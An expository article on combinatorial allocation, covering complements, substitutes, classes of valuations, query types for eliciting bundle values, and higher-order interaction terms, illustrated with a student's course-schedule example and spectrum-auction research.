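# Complements, Substitutes and the Difficulty of Eliciting Values for Bundles

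## Allocating bundles and asking people what they are worth

Many allocation problems involve several indivisible items and several people, each of whom may receive more than one. Governments sell radio spectrum licences to telephone companies, business schools fill the seats in their elective courses, and siblings split the contents of a family house. Economists and computer scientists call this combinatorial allocation, or combinatorial assignment, because people care about combinations of items. A licence for one city may be worth far more to a company that also holds the licence for a neighbouring city, which makes the two licences complements. A second course on the same subject may add little to the first, so the two courses are substitutes. One number per item therefore doesn't describe what a person wants, and whoever runs the allocation also has to find out how people value combinations.

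An *item* is one indivisible thing, such as a course seat or a spectrum licence, and m is the number of items. A *bundle* is any set of items that one person might receive, including a single item. An *allocation* gives each person a bundle, possibly an empty one, and gives no item to more than one person.

### With money and without

In a combinatorial auction, people may bid on whole bundles and pay for what they get. Spectrum sales are the standard example. *Bayesian Optimization-based Combinatorial Assignment* (2022) groups these sales with exchanges for catch shares (tradable rights to part of a fishery's catch) and with university course allocation.

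An important difference in course allocation is that universities do not let students buy seats. *The Combinatorial Assignment Problem* (Budish, 2008) describes problems of this kind, in which people need bundles of indivisible objects, no money may change hands, and the administrator cares about fairness as well as efficiency. In its example, two people each receive two of four objects: a big diamond, a small diamond, a pretty rock and an ugly rock. If one person chooses both of his objects first, he takes both diamonds. This is efficient, since any change would hurt him, but few people would call it fair. Budish prefers to give one person the big diamond and the ugly rock, and the other the small diamond and the pretty rock. The second person may still envy the first, but removing a single object, the big diamond, from the first person's bundle would eliminate the envy.

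A bundle can include things that a person holds at different times. Echenique, Erlanson and Vakarova (2026), in *Fairness and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment*, give the example of dormitory rooms. A student's bundle is a sequence of four rooms, one for each year, and she may care about the whole sequence. A student who hates moving would prefer four years in the same mediocre room to a different, better room each year.

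### What a bundle is worth

A *valuation* is a function v that gives one person's value for every bundle, with v(empty set) = 0. The example below is one student's valuation of three courses, Statistics (S), Programming (P) and Econometrics (E). For now, each number is the most the student would pay for that bundle, in dollars, if the university allowed payment.

| Bundle | Value |
|---|---|
| S | 40 |
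| P | 50 |
| E | 35 |
| SP | 110 |
| SE | 60 |
| PE | 85 |
| SPE | 115 |

An item's *marginal value* is what it adds to a bundle B that a person already holds: v(B with the item) − v(B). Programming adds 50 to an empty schedule, 70 to one with Statistics (110 − 40), and 55 to one with both Statistics and Econometrics (115 − 60). Econometrics is worth 35 alone but adds only 5 once the student has the other two. All the marginal values in this table are positive. Auction theorists usually assume that marginal values are never negative, because a bidder can throw away an item she does not want. They call this assumption free disposal.

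A valuation is *additive* if every bundle is worth the sum of the values of its items. Each course then has a constant marginal value, meaning it adds the same amount to any schedule. This student's valuation is not additive, because the three single values sum to 125 but the bundle of all three courses is worth 115.

If an administrator knew that the student's valuation was additive, he could ask for the value of each of the three courses and add these to get the value of any bundle. Without that knowledge, he has to ask about all seven bundles, because the values of the six smaller ones, together with free disposal, imply only that the full schedule is worth at least 110. With a fourth course, he would have to ask about fifteen.

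### Efficient allocations

An allocation is *efficient* if it maximises the sum of all participants' values. Suppose one seat is left in each course and one classmate also wants them. The classmate's valuation is additive, with 45 for Statistics, 45 for Programming and 30 for Econometrics. There are eight ways to divide three seats between two people. In the best, the student gets Statistics and Programming and the classmate gets Econometrics, for a total of 110 + 30 = 140. In the second best, the student gets Programming and Econometrics and the classmate gets Statistics, for a total of 85 + 45 = 130.

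Adding one person's 110 to another's 30 makes sense only if both numbers are in the same unit. Hudson and Sandholm (2002), in *Effectiveness of preference elicitation in combinatorial auctions*, note that bidders' values must be comparable if their sum is to be maximised, and they make the usual assumption that everyone values bundles in dollars. Students who rate courses from 0 to 100 have no common unit, since an 80 may mean a mild liking for one student and a strong need for another. Economists who study allocation without money therefore mostly aim for a weaker property, Pareto efficiency. It requires only that nobody could gain without somebody else losing, so giving one person both diamonds satisfies it.

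### Three kinds of question

*Preference elicitation* is the process of finding out enough about people's valuations to choose an allocation. This can require much less than learning the valuations in full. *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning* (Blum, Jackson and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of a collector who will pay $100 for a complete set of items and no more than $50 for any set with a piece missing, while a rival bidder would pay at most $50 for the whole lot. Splitting the set between them yields a total value of at most $100, so giving everything to the collector is efficient. The auctioneer can stop asking questions at that point, knowing almost nothing about what either bidder would pay for most bundles.

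Researchers usually model elicitation as a series of questions, or queries, of a few fixed types.

A *value query* is a question about how much a bundle is worth. The student answers 85 when asked what Programming and Econometrics are worth together. We can find any marginal value by subtracting one such answer from another.

A *demand query* is a question about which bundle a person would buy, given a price for every item. Blum and colleagues phrase it as a question to a shopper who sees the price tags in a store. If Statistics and Programming cost 45 each and Econometrics costs 30, the student would gain 110 − 90 = 20 by buying Statistics and Programming. The next best purchase, Programming and Econometrics, would gain her 85 − 75 = 10, and buying all three courses would lose her 5. So she answers "Statistics and Programming". Her answer rules out many valuations, even though it contains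 no amounts. For instance, it implies that Statistics and Programming together are worth at least 90 to her, and at least 15 more than Programming and Econometrics.

A *comparison query* asks a person which of two bundles they prefer. The student values Statistics with Econometrics at 60 and Programming alone at 50, and so picks the pair.

The prices in the demand query above are the classmate's values, so the classmate loses exactly the price of each course the student takes. The total value of an allocation is therefore 120, the classmate's value for all three courses, plus the student's gain from her purchase. When the student picks her best bundle at those prices, she also picks the efficient allocation, with a total of 120 + 20 = 140. Blum and colleagues credit the computer scientist Noam Nisan with the general observation that if one of two bidders has an additive valuation, m value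 queries to that bidder and one demand query to the other are enough to find the efficient allocation, however complicated the other's valuation is. The example takes four queries, while a full description of the student's valuation alone would take seven.

The number of questions is a rough measure of effort, though. To answer that single demand query, the student had to compare eight possible purchases, including buying nothing. Value queries can be laborious too. In *Iterative Combinatorial Auctions*, Parkes (2004) judges elicitation to be perhaps the main obstacle to using combinatorial auctions in practice, and gives the example of an airline bidding for landing slots. To value even one set of slots, the airline has to work out the schedule it would fly, how it would market the flights and what revenue they would bring.

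Finding out what bundles are worth would be hard even if everyone were honest, and people may also misreport their values if they expect to gain by it. In auctions, Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments charge each bidder for the loss that their presence causes the others. This makes honest answers in every bidder's interest, provided that the auctioneer finds the efficient allocation. That remedy isn't available without money. Budish reports theorems showing that, in this setting, the only rules that are both Pareto efficient and proof against misreporting are dictatorships, in which some people choose everything they want before others choose anything. Practical rules for course allocation give up a little efficiency or a little protection against misreporting.

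### Amounts and rankings

Value queries produce *cardinal* reports, which state amounts, while comparison queries produce *ordinal* reports, which state only an order. The student's order over the seven bundles, from best to worst, is SPE, SP, PE, SE, P, S, E. This order does not show that SPE is worth 5 more than SP and that SP is worth 25 more than PE.

Finding the efficient allocation can require knowing how much bidders value bundles, not just how they rank them. In an example from Hudson and Sandholm, bidder 1 values items A and B together at 8, A at 4 and B at 3. Bidder 2 values the pair at 9, A at 1 and B at 6. The efficient allocation gives A to bidder 1 and B to bidder 2, for a total of 10. If bidder 2's value for the pair rises from 9 to 11, both bidders still rank every bundle as before, but the efficient allocation gives both items to bidder 2. So an auctioneer could not tell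 the two cases apart with any number of comparison queries.

Course allocation can often work from students' rankings of schedules alone. The leading mechanism in practice is Course Match, which business schools including Wharton and Columbia have adopted. Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues (2022) describe its core procedure in *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation*. Students receive nearly equal budgets of artificial currency, a computer searches for course prices at which demand roughly matches the number of seats, and each student gets her favourite permissible schedule among those she can afford. Only her ranking of schedules matters in the last step, so doubling all the values she reports would not change her courses.

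In a demand query without money, unlike one in an auction, the participant picks the best bundle within a budget, because leftover tokens are worth nothing. Budish gives an example of what happens when a school overlooks this. A student has 1,000 points and bids 700, 200, 50 and 50 on courses A, B, C and D, which is also how she values them. The prices turn out to be 900, 250, 100 and 75. Her points would cover A and C, which are worth 750 to her. But the bidding systems that many universities ran at the time compared each bid with the price of its course, as if unspent points were money she could keep. All her bids are below the prices, so she gets no courses.

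Rankings are also thought to be easier to give than numerical values. Soumalias and colleagues consider it unnatural to ask for amounts in a setting without money. Their system asks questions of the form "Do you prefer course schedule A or B?", a choice they support by citing earlier work on how little mental effort such questions take. In *Logarithmic Comparison-Query Complexity for EF1 Allocations*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2026) add that numerical reports may expose private information, and that a person's value for a bundle depends on things like effort and time that are hard to put into figures. Their paper is theoretical and assumes that people's comparisons are reliable.

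They prove that when valuations are additive, relatively few comparisons can be enough to find an allocation that is fair in the sense of Budish's diamond example, where removing one item from the other person's bundle ends any envy. For a fixed number of people, the number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of items, so for a long enough list it is far below one per item. They mention an inheritance with roughly 1,400 goods and ten siblings as a case where this is attractive. However, their bound on the number of comparisons also grows with the eighth power of the number of people, so the result is of most interest for a few people and a very long list.

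*Witness-Certified Fair Division with Comparison Queries* (2026) defines a comparison query so that a person who is indifferent between two bundles may give either answer. A single answer therefore shows that one bundle is worth at least as much to that person as the other, but cannot confirm that they are equal.

Comparisons between bundles can also fail to show that a valuation is not additive. Suppose a second student has an additive valuation and the same values for single courses as the student in the table, 40 for Statistics, 50 for Programming and 35 for Econometrics. He values SP at 90, PE at 85, SE at 75 and all three courses at 125. His order is SPE, SP, PE, SE, P, S, E, the same as the first student's, so no comparison between two bundles would distinguish them. With equal budgets of tokens, they would choose the same schedule at any prices. With real money, at prices of 45 for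 Statistics, 45 for Programming and 30 for Econometrics, the additive student would buy Programming and Econometrics, while the other would buy Statistics and Programming.

Some rankings do rule out an additive valuation. One example is a student who prefers Statistics to Econometrics but prefers Programming with Econometrics to Programming with Statistics. If the valuation were additive, adding Programming to both options would preserve the order.

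## What makes items complements or substitutes

A valuation is not additive when holding one item changes the marginal value of another. Two items are *complements* if each adds more value for a person who already holds the other, and *substitutes* if each adds less. In the course table, Statistics adds 40 to an empty schedule, 60 to one with Programming (110 − 50), 25 to one with Econometrics (60 − 35) and 30 to one with both (115 − 85). For this student, Statistics and Programming are complements, and Statistics and Econometrics are substitutes. Comparing a pair's value with the sum of its items' separate values gives the same answer, since Statistics and Programming are worth 110 together and 90 separately.

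The effect is mutual. Programming raises the marginal value of Statistics by 20, from 40 to 60, and Statistics raises that of Programming by the same amount. One number therefore describes the joint effect of two items i and j on a person who already holds a bundle B:

v(B with i and j) − v(B with i) − v(B with j) + v(B)

Balkanski and Paes Leme (2018), in *On the Construction of Substitutes*, treat this number as the discrete version of a second derivative. It is positive for complements, negative for substitutes, and zero when having one item doesn't change the value of the other. The student's joint effects are as follows.

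| Pair | With nothing else held | With the third course held |
|---|---|---|
| S and P | +20 | +5 |
| S and E | −15 | −30 |
| P and E | 0 | −15 |

The last row shows why we can't always classify a pair of items without knowing the rest of the bundle. Programming and Econometrics are worth 85 together, exactly the sum of their separate values, so they don't interact on their own. If the student already has Statistics, Programming adds 70 and Econometrics adds 20, but the two together add only 75 (115 − 40). That is 15 less than the sum of 70 and 20, which makes them substitutes once she has Statistics. Even accurate answers about only Programming and Econometrics would not reveal this, so some interactions need a term for three courses at once.

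### Where interactions come from

Two courses that cover the same material are usually substitutes, because a student learns it only once. The student profiles in *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025), for example, list groups of courses with overlapping content as substitutes. A timetable clash is a more extreme case, because a student can attend only one of the two classes, so the pair is worth only as much as the better one.

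Prerequisites can make seats in two courses complements, whatever the courses are about. *Fair Allocation with Dichotomous Preferences over Item Complements* (Pyne, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) describes a student who wants courses A and B in the fall so that she can take course C in the spring. A seat in only one of them won't get her into C.

Workload depends more on how many courses a student takes than on which ones. She may manage any two but struggle with a third, so no two courses are substitutes for her until she already has another. This could explain why Programming and Econometrics interact only when Statistics is in the schedule. Soumalias and colleagues simulate students with related preferences. A schedule earns a bonus that depends on how many courses it includes from a set of complements, and a penalty that depends on how many it includes from a set of substitutes.

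A university can work out some of these interactions from its own timetable, without asking anyone. *Deploying Fair and Efficient Course Allocation Mechanisms* (2025) relies on a similar idea. Its survey covered only single courses, to spare students the effort of judging bundles, and the researchers then combined the answers with constraints to model students' preferences as submodular, or nearly so. This seems reasonable for clashes and credit limits, but it can't capture a combination that is valuable because of a particular student's plans.

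In spectrum auctions, licences are complements mainly when they cover neighbouring areas, because together they let a telephone company offer continuous coverage over a larger area. *Synergies in Wireless Telephony* found signs of this in the first two US auctions of licences for broadband PCS, a set of mobile-phone frequencies. Prices were higher when the highest losing bidder had adjacent licences. In an ascending auction, the price stops rising when the last rival gives up, so it reflects what the licence was worth to that bidder.

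The size of the effect is harder to estimate. Xiao and Yuan (2019), in a draft of *License Complementarity and Package Bidding*, studied a 2008 US auction with 214 bidders and 1,099 licences. They reasoned that a company that starts bidding on a licence midway through the auction, after its price has risen, must now expect to win other licences that make this one more valuable. That gives a lower bound on the complementarity, and a company's decision to stop bidding gives an upper bound. They estimated the total complementarity in a nationwide licence with 1 MHz of bandwidth at about $0.87 billion. Fox and Bajari had earlier estimated $120 billion for a nationwide licence with more bandwidth, but they warned readers that this figure, twelve times the total of all bids in the auction they studied, was absurdly high.

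Licences can be substitutes too. Feige, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *A Unifying Hierarchy of Valuations with Complements and Substitutes*, describe a bidder who wants either band A or band B, but needs the same band in two neighbouring regions. The two band-A licences are complements, as are the two band-B licences. But the A and B licences for the same region are substitutes, as are the A and B pairs, because the bidder will use only one band. *Beyond Revenue and Welfare* (2025), a study of Canada's 3800 MHz auction, similarly simulates bidders with diminishing returns within a product and synergies across products.

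Airport slots can also be either complements or substitutes. An airline that lands at a busy airport has to leave again, so a landing slot is worth little without a take-off slot at a suitable time. But for an airline with one flight to schedule, two landing slots ten minutes apart are close substitutes.

### Classes of valuation

Researchers sort valuations into classes by the interactions they allow between items. An auctioneer who knows that all bidders' valuations belong to a narrow class can often find a good allocation with far fewer questions. The table gives an example of each main class, with three items A, B and C.

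| Class | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit-demand | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Gross substitutes | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Submodular | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| XOS | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Subadditive | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Supermodular | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Single-minded | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The submodular, XOS and subadditive examples come from *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* (Lehmann, Lehmann and Nisan, 2002), which shows how the first five classes are related.

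In a *unit-demand* valuation, a bundle is worth as much as its best item. For example, a student with one free hour can attend only one course, however many seats she gets. Under the *gross substitutes* condition, raising the price of some items never lowers the demand for the others. A student with two free hours, for whom a bundle is worth its best two courses, meets this condition, and so does anyone with an additive valuation. In a *submodular* valuation, an item's marginal value never rises as the bundle grows. A student who needs four more credits and values each needed credit at 1 has a submodular valuation over two-credit courses A and B and a four-credit course C.

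An *XOS*, or fractionally subadditive, valuation is the maximum of several additive valuations. Suppose a student can either specialise in any one course, which is worth 2 to her, or use all her courses towards a general certificate, for which each counts 1. One or two courses are worth 2, and three are worth 3. The marginal values of the first, second and third courses are 2, 0 and 1, so this valuation is not submodular.

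A valuation is *subadditive* if splitting a bundle into two parts never lowers its total value. The example is subadditive, because 2 + 2 is at least 3 and 2 + 3 is at least 5. But it isn't XOS. If it were, one of its additive valuations would value the three items at 5 in total, and so would value some pair at 10/3 or more, but every pair is worth only 3.

Each of these five classes contains all those above it in the table, and each example falls outside the class in the row above:

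unit-demand ⊂ gross substitutes ⊂ submodular ⊂ XOS ⊂ subadditive

Every submodular valuation is the maximum of several additive ones. Lehmann and colleagues prove this by adding the items one at a time and recording each one's marginal value, which gives one additive valuation for every possible order. For any bundle, an order that begins with the bundle's items gives exactly its value. Other orders give no more, because an item's marginal value never rises when more items come before it.

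Subadditive valuations have no complements at the start, because no two bundles are worth more together than apart. Complements can still appear once a person holds an item. In the table's subadditive example, a person who already holds one item gains 1 from either of the others but 3 from both. Lehmann and colleagues call such complementarities hidden, and note that submodular valuations are exactly those with no complementarities, whatever the person already holds.

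### Why gross substitutes is stricter than decreasing marginal value

The student who needs four credits shows why a submodular valuation can fail the gross substitutes condition. If A costs nothing, B costs 1 and C costs 2, she buys A and B and gains 4 − 1 = 3. If the price of A rises to 2, she does best to buy C alone and gain 2. She no longer buys B, although its price has not changed.

A and B are worth 2 each and 4 together, so they don't interact directly here. But they can replace C only together, so when A becomes too expensive, B is no longer useful for replacing C. Decreasing marginal value restricts what an item adds as a bundle grows. The gross substitutes condition also restricts how a person switches between bundles when prices change, and a switch can involve several items at once.

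Balkanski and Paes Leme use joint effects to distinguish submodular valuations from gross substitutes. A valuation is submodular if every joint effect is zero or negative, whatever else the person holds. Gross substitutes also requires that, among any three items, no pair has a higher joint effect than both of the other pairs. In the four-credit example, the joint effect of A and B is 0, while those of A with C and of B with C are both −2, so the valuation is not gross substitutes.

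Few valuations have the exact tie that gross substitutes requires. Lehmann and colleagues prove that with three or more items, gross substitutes valuations have zero volume in the space of all valuations, while submodular ones have positive volume. A valuation picked at random would sometimes be submodular but essentially never satisfy gross substitutes.

We also can't always treat a submodular valuation as a slightly inaccurate version of one with gross substitutes. *Are Gross Substitutes a Substitute for Submodular Valuations?* (Dobzinski, Feige and colleagues, 2021) gives submodular valuations that no gross substitutes valuation approximates within a constant factor. The unavoidable error grows with the number of items m, at least in proportion to log m / log log m, which is slow growth. For any three items, the gap is modest. We can split A, B and C into a pair and a single item in three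 ways, and with gross substitutes no split may have a higher total value than both of the others. In the four-credit example, AB and C total 8, while each of the other two splits totals 6, or three quarters as much. Dobzinski and colleagues prove that with any submodular valuation, the better of the other two splits has at least three quarters of the highest total.

The condition has large practical benefits when it holds. Kelso and Crawford introduced it in 1982 so that a certain kind of auction would end with prices at which everyone could buy the items they preferred without conflict. It also makes shopping simple, because a person can always find her best purchase by repeatedly adding the item that brings the largest gain until no item brings one. This method can fail with any other valuation. If A and B cost 0.5 each and C costs 1.5, the student who needs four credits would start with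 C, gain 2.5, and stop, but buying A and B together would have gained her 3.

### Valuations with complements

In a *supermodular* valuation, an item's marginal value never falls as the bundle grows. The marginal values in the table's example are 1, 2 and 3. A *single-minded* bidder wants one particular bundle of two or more items, and would pay the same for any bundle that contains it and nothing for any other. In the table she wants A and B, and each is worthless to her without the other, so her valuation is also supermodular. Additive valuations are both submodular and supermodular.

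The student's valuation of Statistics, Programming and Econometrics fits none of these classes. Statistics and Programming are worth 110 together, but their separate values add up to only 90, so the valuation isn't subadditive and therefore can't be XOS, submodular, gross substitutes or unit-demand. Statistics and Econometrics are worth 60 together, but their separate values add up to 75, so it isn't supermodular or single-minded either.

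### How much attention complements deserve

Lehmann and colleagues argue that theorists should concentrate on submodular valuations. Most of microeconomics already assumes decreasing marginal values, and they think this assumption is often justified in practice. They consider the subadditive class too broad, because it allows hidden complementarities, and gross substitutes too narrow. Submodular valuations also allow a simple allocation method, which takes the items in any order and gives each to the person whose value it increases most, given what they have already received. If everyone's valuation is submodular, this method always achieves at least half of the highest possible total value.

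Complements interfere with this method, as the example of the student and her additive classmate shows. The classmate values Statistics at 45, Programming at 45 and Econometrics at 30. If Statistics comes first, the classmate gets it, because it is worth only 40 to the student on its own. The student then gets the other two courses, for a total of 130. Five of the six possible orders end at this total. The efficient total of 140 results only from the order Programming, Statistics, Econometrics, in which the student already has Programming when Statistics comes up.

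Lehmann and colleagues extend their guarantee to valuations with limited complements. If adding other items to a bundle never multiplies an item's marginal value by more than *a*, the method achieves at least 1/(1 + *a*) of the highest total. The largest such increase in the student's valuation is for Statistics, from 40 to 60, so *a* is 1.5 and the guarantee is 40 per cent.

In *Combinatorial Auctions with Restricted Complements*, first presented in 2012, Abraham, Babaioff and colleagues (2018) argue that complements are "an important, unavoidable aspect of combinatorial auctions". Complements are common in spectrum sales, yet most work by computer scientists had assumed there were none, partly because they make the problem so hard. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a reasonable share of the highest total value when there are many items, even if every bidder is single-minded.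 Abraham and colleagues limit the size of the complements by giving each item a base value and adding bonuses only for certain sets of at most r items. Their fast algorithm achieves at least 1/r of the highest total value. The bonuses can't be negative, so the model can't represent substitutes.

Near the end of their paper, Lehmann and colleagues concede that many real valuations are not submodular and that complementarities are among the main reasons people developed combinatorial auctions. So the case for concentrating on submodular valuations in auctions rests more on what theorists can prove about them than on how well they describe real bidders.

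In course allocation the assumption is easier to defend, because overlaps, clashes and workload all create substitutes. Pyne and colleagues study preferences that are "submodular in the large" but include some complements, and they find that even complementary pairs can rule out outcomes that are both fair and efficient. In their example, one person wants items 1 and 2 together, or 3 and 4, while another wants 1 and 3 together, or 2 and 4. Giving either person a useful pair leaves the other with nothing useful, and the only Pareto-efficient allocations give all four items to one person. Budish's fix for the diamonds doesn't work here, because removing one item doesn't end the other person's envy. The remaining three still include a pair that person wants.

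Feige and colleagues classify valuations that, like the student's, mix complements with substitutes. A valuation is at level k if its value for each bundle is the highest given by several simpler valuations, each made up of base values and non-negative bonuses for sets of at most k items. Level 1 is the XOS class, and the top level, m, includes every valuation with free disposal. The student's valuation is at level 2 because it gives each bundle the higher of its values under two plans, whose only bonus is for a pair of courses. In the first plan, Statistics is worth 40, Programming 50 and Econometrics 5, with a bonus of 20 for taking Statistics and Programming together. In the second, Statistics is worth 25, Programming 50 and Econometrics 35, with no bonus. Statistics with Econometrics is worth 45 under the first plan and 60 under the second, so the student values the pair at 60. All three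 courses are worth 115 under the first plan and 110 under the second, so the student values the full schedule at 115.

Another measure is the supermodular degree, which *A Simple and Approximately Optimal Mechanism for a Buyer with Complements* (2016) defines as the largest number of other items that can raise any one item's marginal value. The student's valuation has degree 1, since Statistics and Programming raise each other's marginal values and Econometrics raises neither. Feige and colleagues prove that a valuation of degree k is at level k + 1 or lower. They also give an algorithm that uses demand queries and achieves at least 1/(k + 1) of the highest total value when everyone's valuation is at level k. For people with valuations like the student's, the algorithm guarantees at least a third.

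## Pairwise and higher-order interaction terms

Programming and Econometrics don't interact on their own, but become substitutes once the student also has Statistics. To record this, we need numbers for sets of courses as well as for single courses. An *interaction term* w(T) is the amount that a set T of two or more items adds to or subtracts from a bundle's value, beyond what the smaller sets inside T account for. Together with the values of single items, these terms completely describe a valuation. They also help explain which descriptions are short and what a shorter one leaves out.

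### Writing a valuation as a sum of terms

Single items get a term too, which is just their value alone. The value of a bundle B is then the sum of the terms of all the non-empty sets inside it:

v(B) = Σ w(T), over all non-empty T ⊆ B

We can find the terms by starting with small bundles and working up. Statistics and Programming are worth 40 and 50 alone and 110 together, so w(SP) = 110 − 90 = 20. Similarly, w(SE) = 60 − 75 = −15 and w(PE) = 85 − 85 = 0. The terms for single courses and pairs add up to 125 + 20 − 15 + 0 = 130, but the full schedule is worth 115, so w(SPE) = 115 − 130 = −15.

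| Set | S | P | E | SP | SE | PE | SPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value v | 40 | 50 | 35 | 110 | 60 | 85 | 115 |
| Term w | 40 | 50 | 35 | +20 | −15 | 0 | −15 |

This procedure works for any valuation, and at each step only one number makes the sum come out right. Every valuation therefore has exactly one set of terms. Chevaleyre, Endriss and colleagues (2008), in *Multiagent resource allocation in k-additive domains*, prove in this way that the form can express any valuation, and they also give a formula that yields each term directly:

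w(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) v(R), over all R ⊆ T

Here |T| is the number of items in T. The formula adds the value of T, subtracts the values of its subsets with one item fewer, adds those with two items fewer, and so on. For the three courses this gives 115 − (110 + 60 + 85) + (40 + 50 + 35) = −15, as before.

The formula works because the term of every set smaller than T cancels out, leaving only w(T), when each value on the right is written as its own sum of terms. For example, w(S) appears in v(SPE) and v(S), which have plus signs, and in v(SP) and v(SE), which have minus signs. Mathematicians call this step Möbius inversion.

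The term for a pair is the joint effect from the previous section when the student holds nothing else. For Statistics and Programming, this is +20. If she already has Econometrics, their joint effect is +5. The term for all three courses is the difference, 5 − 20 = −15. The other two pairs give the same number, since −30 − (−15) and −15 − 0 are also −15. A term for three items therefore measures how much any one of them changes the joint effect of the other two. In general, the joint effect of two items is the sum of the terms for every set that contains both items and otherwise only items the person already holds.

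When no term is negative, w(T) can be read as the value of an activity that requires exactly the items in T, as in *A Simple and Approximately Optimal Mechanism for a Buyer with Complements*. A table, a chair and cutlery allow the buyer to eat at home, and two sofas and a television allow her to host a film night. The paper represents substitutes separately, through a limit on how much furniture fits in her flat. Negative terms can also represent substitutes, by subtracting the value of activities that she can't have all at once.

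### Limiting the size of interactions

With m items there are 2^m − 1 terms, one for each nonempty bundle, so writing a valuation as a sum of terms is more compact only if most of the terms are zero. A valuation is *k-wise dependent* if all its interaction terms for sets of more than k items are zero. Conitzer, Sandholm and Santi (2005), in *Combinatorial Auctions with K-Wise Dependent Valuations*, arrange these valuations in a hierarchy G1 ⊂ G2 ⊂ ... ⊂ Gm. The first level contains the additive valuations, the second adds interactions between pairs, and the last contains every valuation. The student's valuation is at the third level, but would be at the second if the full schedule were worth 130 instead of 115.

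The number of terms that could be non-zero grows much more slowly at the lower levels:

| Number of items | Additive | Up to pairs | Up to triples | All sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 14 | 15 |
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 175 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 20 | 210 | 1,350 | 1,048,575 |
| 30 | 30 | 465 | 4,525 | 1,073,741,823 |

Chevaleyre and colleagues think a small k will be reasonable in many applications, because the larger a bundle is, the harder it is for someone to estimate what she gains from having all of it together, beyond the gains from its parts. They also expect that leaving out the terms for the largest sets will often give a good approximation. Weissteiner, Wendler and colleagues (2020), in *Fourier Analysis-based Iterative Combinatorial Auctions*, similarly suggest that real bidders have limited cognitive abilities or use simple models to work out their values, so their reports contain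 only limited complementarity and substitutability.

These arguments are about what people can estimate, but an interaction can exist even if nobody estimates it in advance. A student may not know how much a third demanding course will strain her until she is taking all three. Her reported valuation could then include only pairwise terms even though the value she gets depends on a three-way interaction.

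If each interaction term involves at most k items, a small k makes preferences easier to communicate. Conitzer and colleagues show that for any fixed k, the amount of information needed to describe preferences grows only polynomially with the number of items. But they also prove that finding the efficient allocation is NP-hard even when only pairs of items interact, which means that no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

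A variation on an argument in Feige and Izsak's *Welfare Maximization and the Supermodular Degree* (2013) helps explain the difficulty. Suppose three students have the same valuation and each course has one seat. Each course is worth one point for every other course it clashes with, and each clashing pair has an interaction term of −1. The students' total value can equal the sum of the courses' points only if nobody gets two clashing courses. Deciding whether this is possible is the same as deciding whether the nodes of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no link joins two nodes of the same colour, which is a standard NP-hard problem.

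Finding the best bundle can be hard even for a single buyer. In an example from Feige and Izsak, each item is worth 3 on its own, costs 2, and has an interaction term of −1 with each of three other items. Each item she buys adds 1 to her gain, and each interacting pair subtracts 1. Her largest possible gain is therefore the size of the largest set with no interacting pairs, which is NP-hard to find. Feige and Izsak also show that if every item interacts with at most two others, she can find her best bundle quickly from the list of terms.

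### What cutting off at pairs costs

Suppose the university adds a fourth course, Writing (W), and allows three courses per student. Writing is worth 18 to the student in any schedule, so all its interaction terms are zero. The student's two best schedules are Statistics, Programming and Writing, worth 110 + 18 = 128, and Statistics, Programming and Econometrics, worth 115.

An administrator might use only the values of single courses, or those values and the terms for pairs. Either way, he would choose the wrong schedule:

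| Schedule | True value | Additive model | Pairwise model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPE | 115 | 125 | 130 |
| SPW | 128 | 108 | 128 |

The student loses 13 by getting Econometrics instead of Writing. The pairwise model is nevertheless exact for 14 of the 16 bundles, counting the empty one, while the additive model is exact for 10. The pairwise model overvalues the other two bundles, which contain Statistics, Programming and Econometrics together, by 15. Its estimate for SPE is further from the true value than the additive estimate because it includes the bonus of 20 for Statistics and Programming but leaves out the later penalty.

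How often this matters depends on the alternatives. If Writing is worth x, the student is better off with Writing than with Econometrics whenever x is above 5. The additive model chooses Writing only if x is above 35, and the pairwise model only if x is above 20. Adding the pair terms therefore halves the width of the range in which the administrator makes the wrong choice, from 30 to 15.

Leaving out a negative interaction term makes a model overvalue some bundles, and a search for the highest-value bundle is likely to pick those. A model that is accurate for nearly every bundle can therefore still lead to poor choices between them.

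### Short descriptions with many terms

A valuation that is simple to describe in words can still need every possible term. Suppose a student values a seat in any section of a course at 1, and more seats add nothing. Two sections are worth 1 together, but their single terms add up to 2, so each pair has a term of −1. For three sections, the single terms add up to 3 and the pair terms to −3, so the term for all three must be +1. Feige and Izsak point out that this pattern continues, with a term of +1 for every set with an odd number of items and −1 for every set with an even number. With 10 sections, there are 1,023 non-zero terms.

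The example also shows that the sign of a higher-order term doesn't tell us whether items are complements. Three interchangeable sections are perfect substitutes, but their three-way term is positive only because it corrects the pair penalties, which together subtract too much.

If we cut off this valuation at pairs, bundles of one to five sections get values of 1, 1, 0, −2 and −5. The true value is always 1, so the errors for large bundles are large. The model still leads to a good choice because it is exact for bundles of at most two sections, it never overvalues a larger one, and the student never needs more than one section. No bundle's modeled value can therefore exceed the true value of the best bundle. The same holds if the sections have different values, provided that the penalty for each pair equals the lower of its two values. Expressing this preference takes n(n − 1)/2 pair entries,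 or 45 for 10 sections, although one sentence could describe it. This is relevant to Course Match, where students can adjust the values of pairs of courses but not of larger sets.

Pair terms are less useful for a student who has time for any two of several courses, each worth 1. Any two courses are worth the sum of their values, so all the pair terms are zero and the pairwise model is additive. It values three courses at 3, although she can use only two. She could report an artificial penalty of 0.6 for each pair, making one, two and three courses appear to be worth 1, 1.4 and 1.2. That would steer her towards two courses, but it would also understate the value of a pair, so she might get a less valuable alternative instead.

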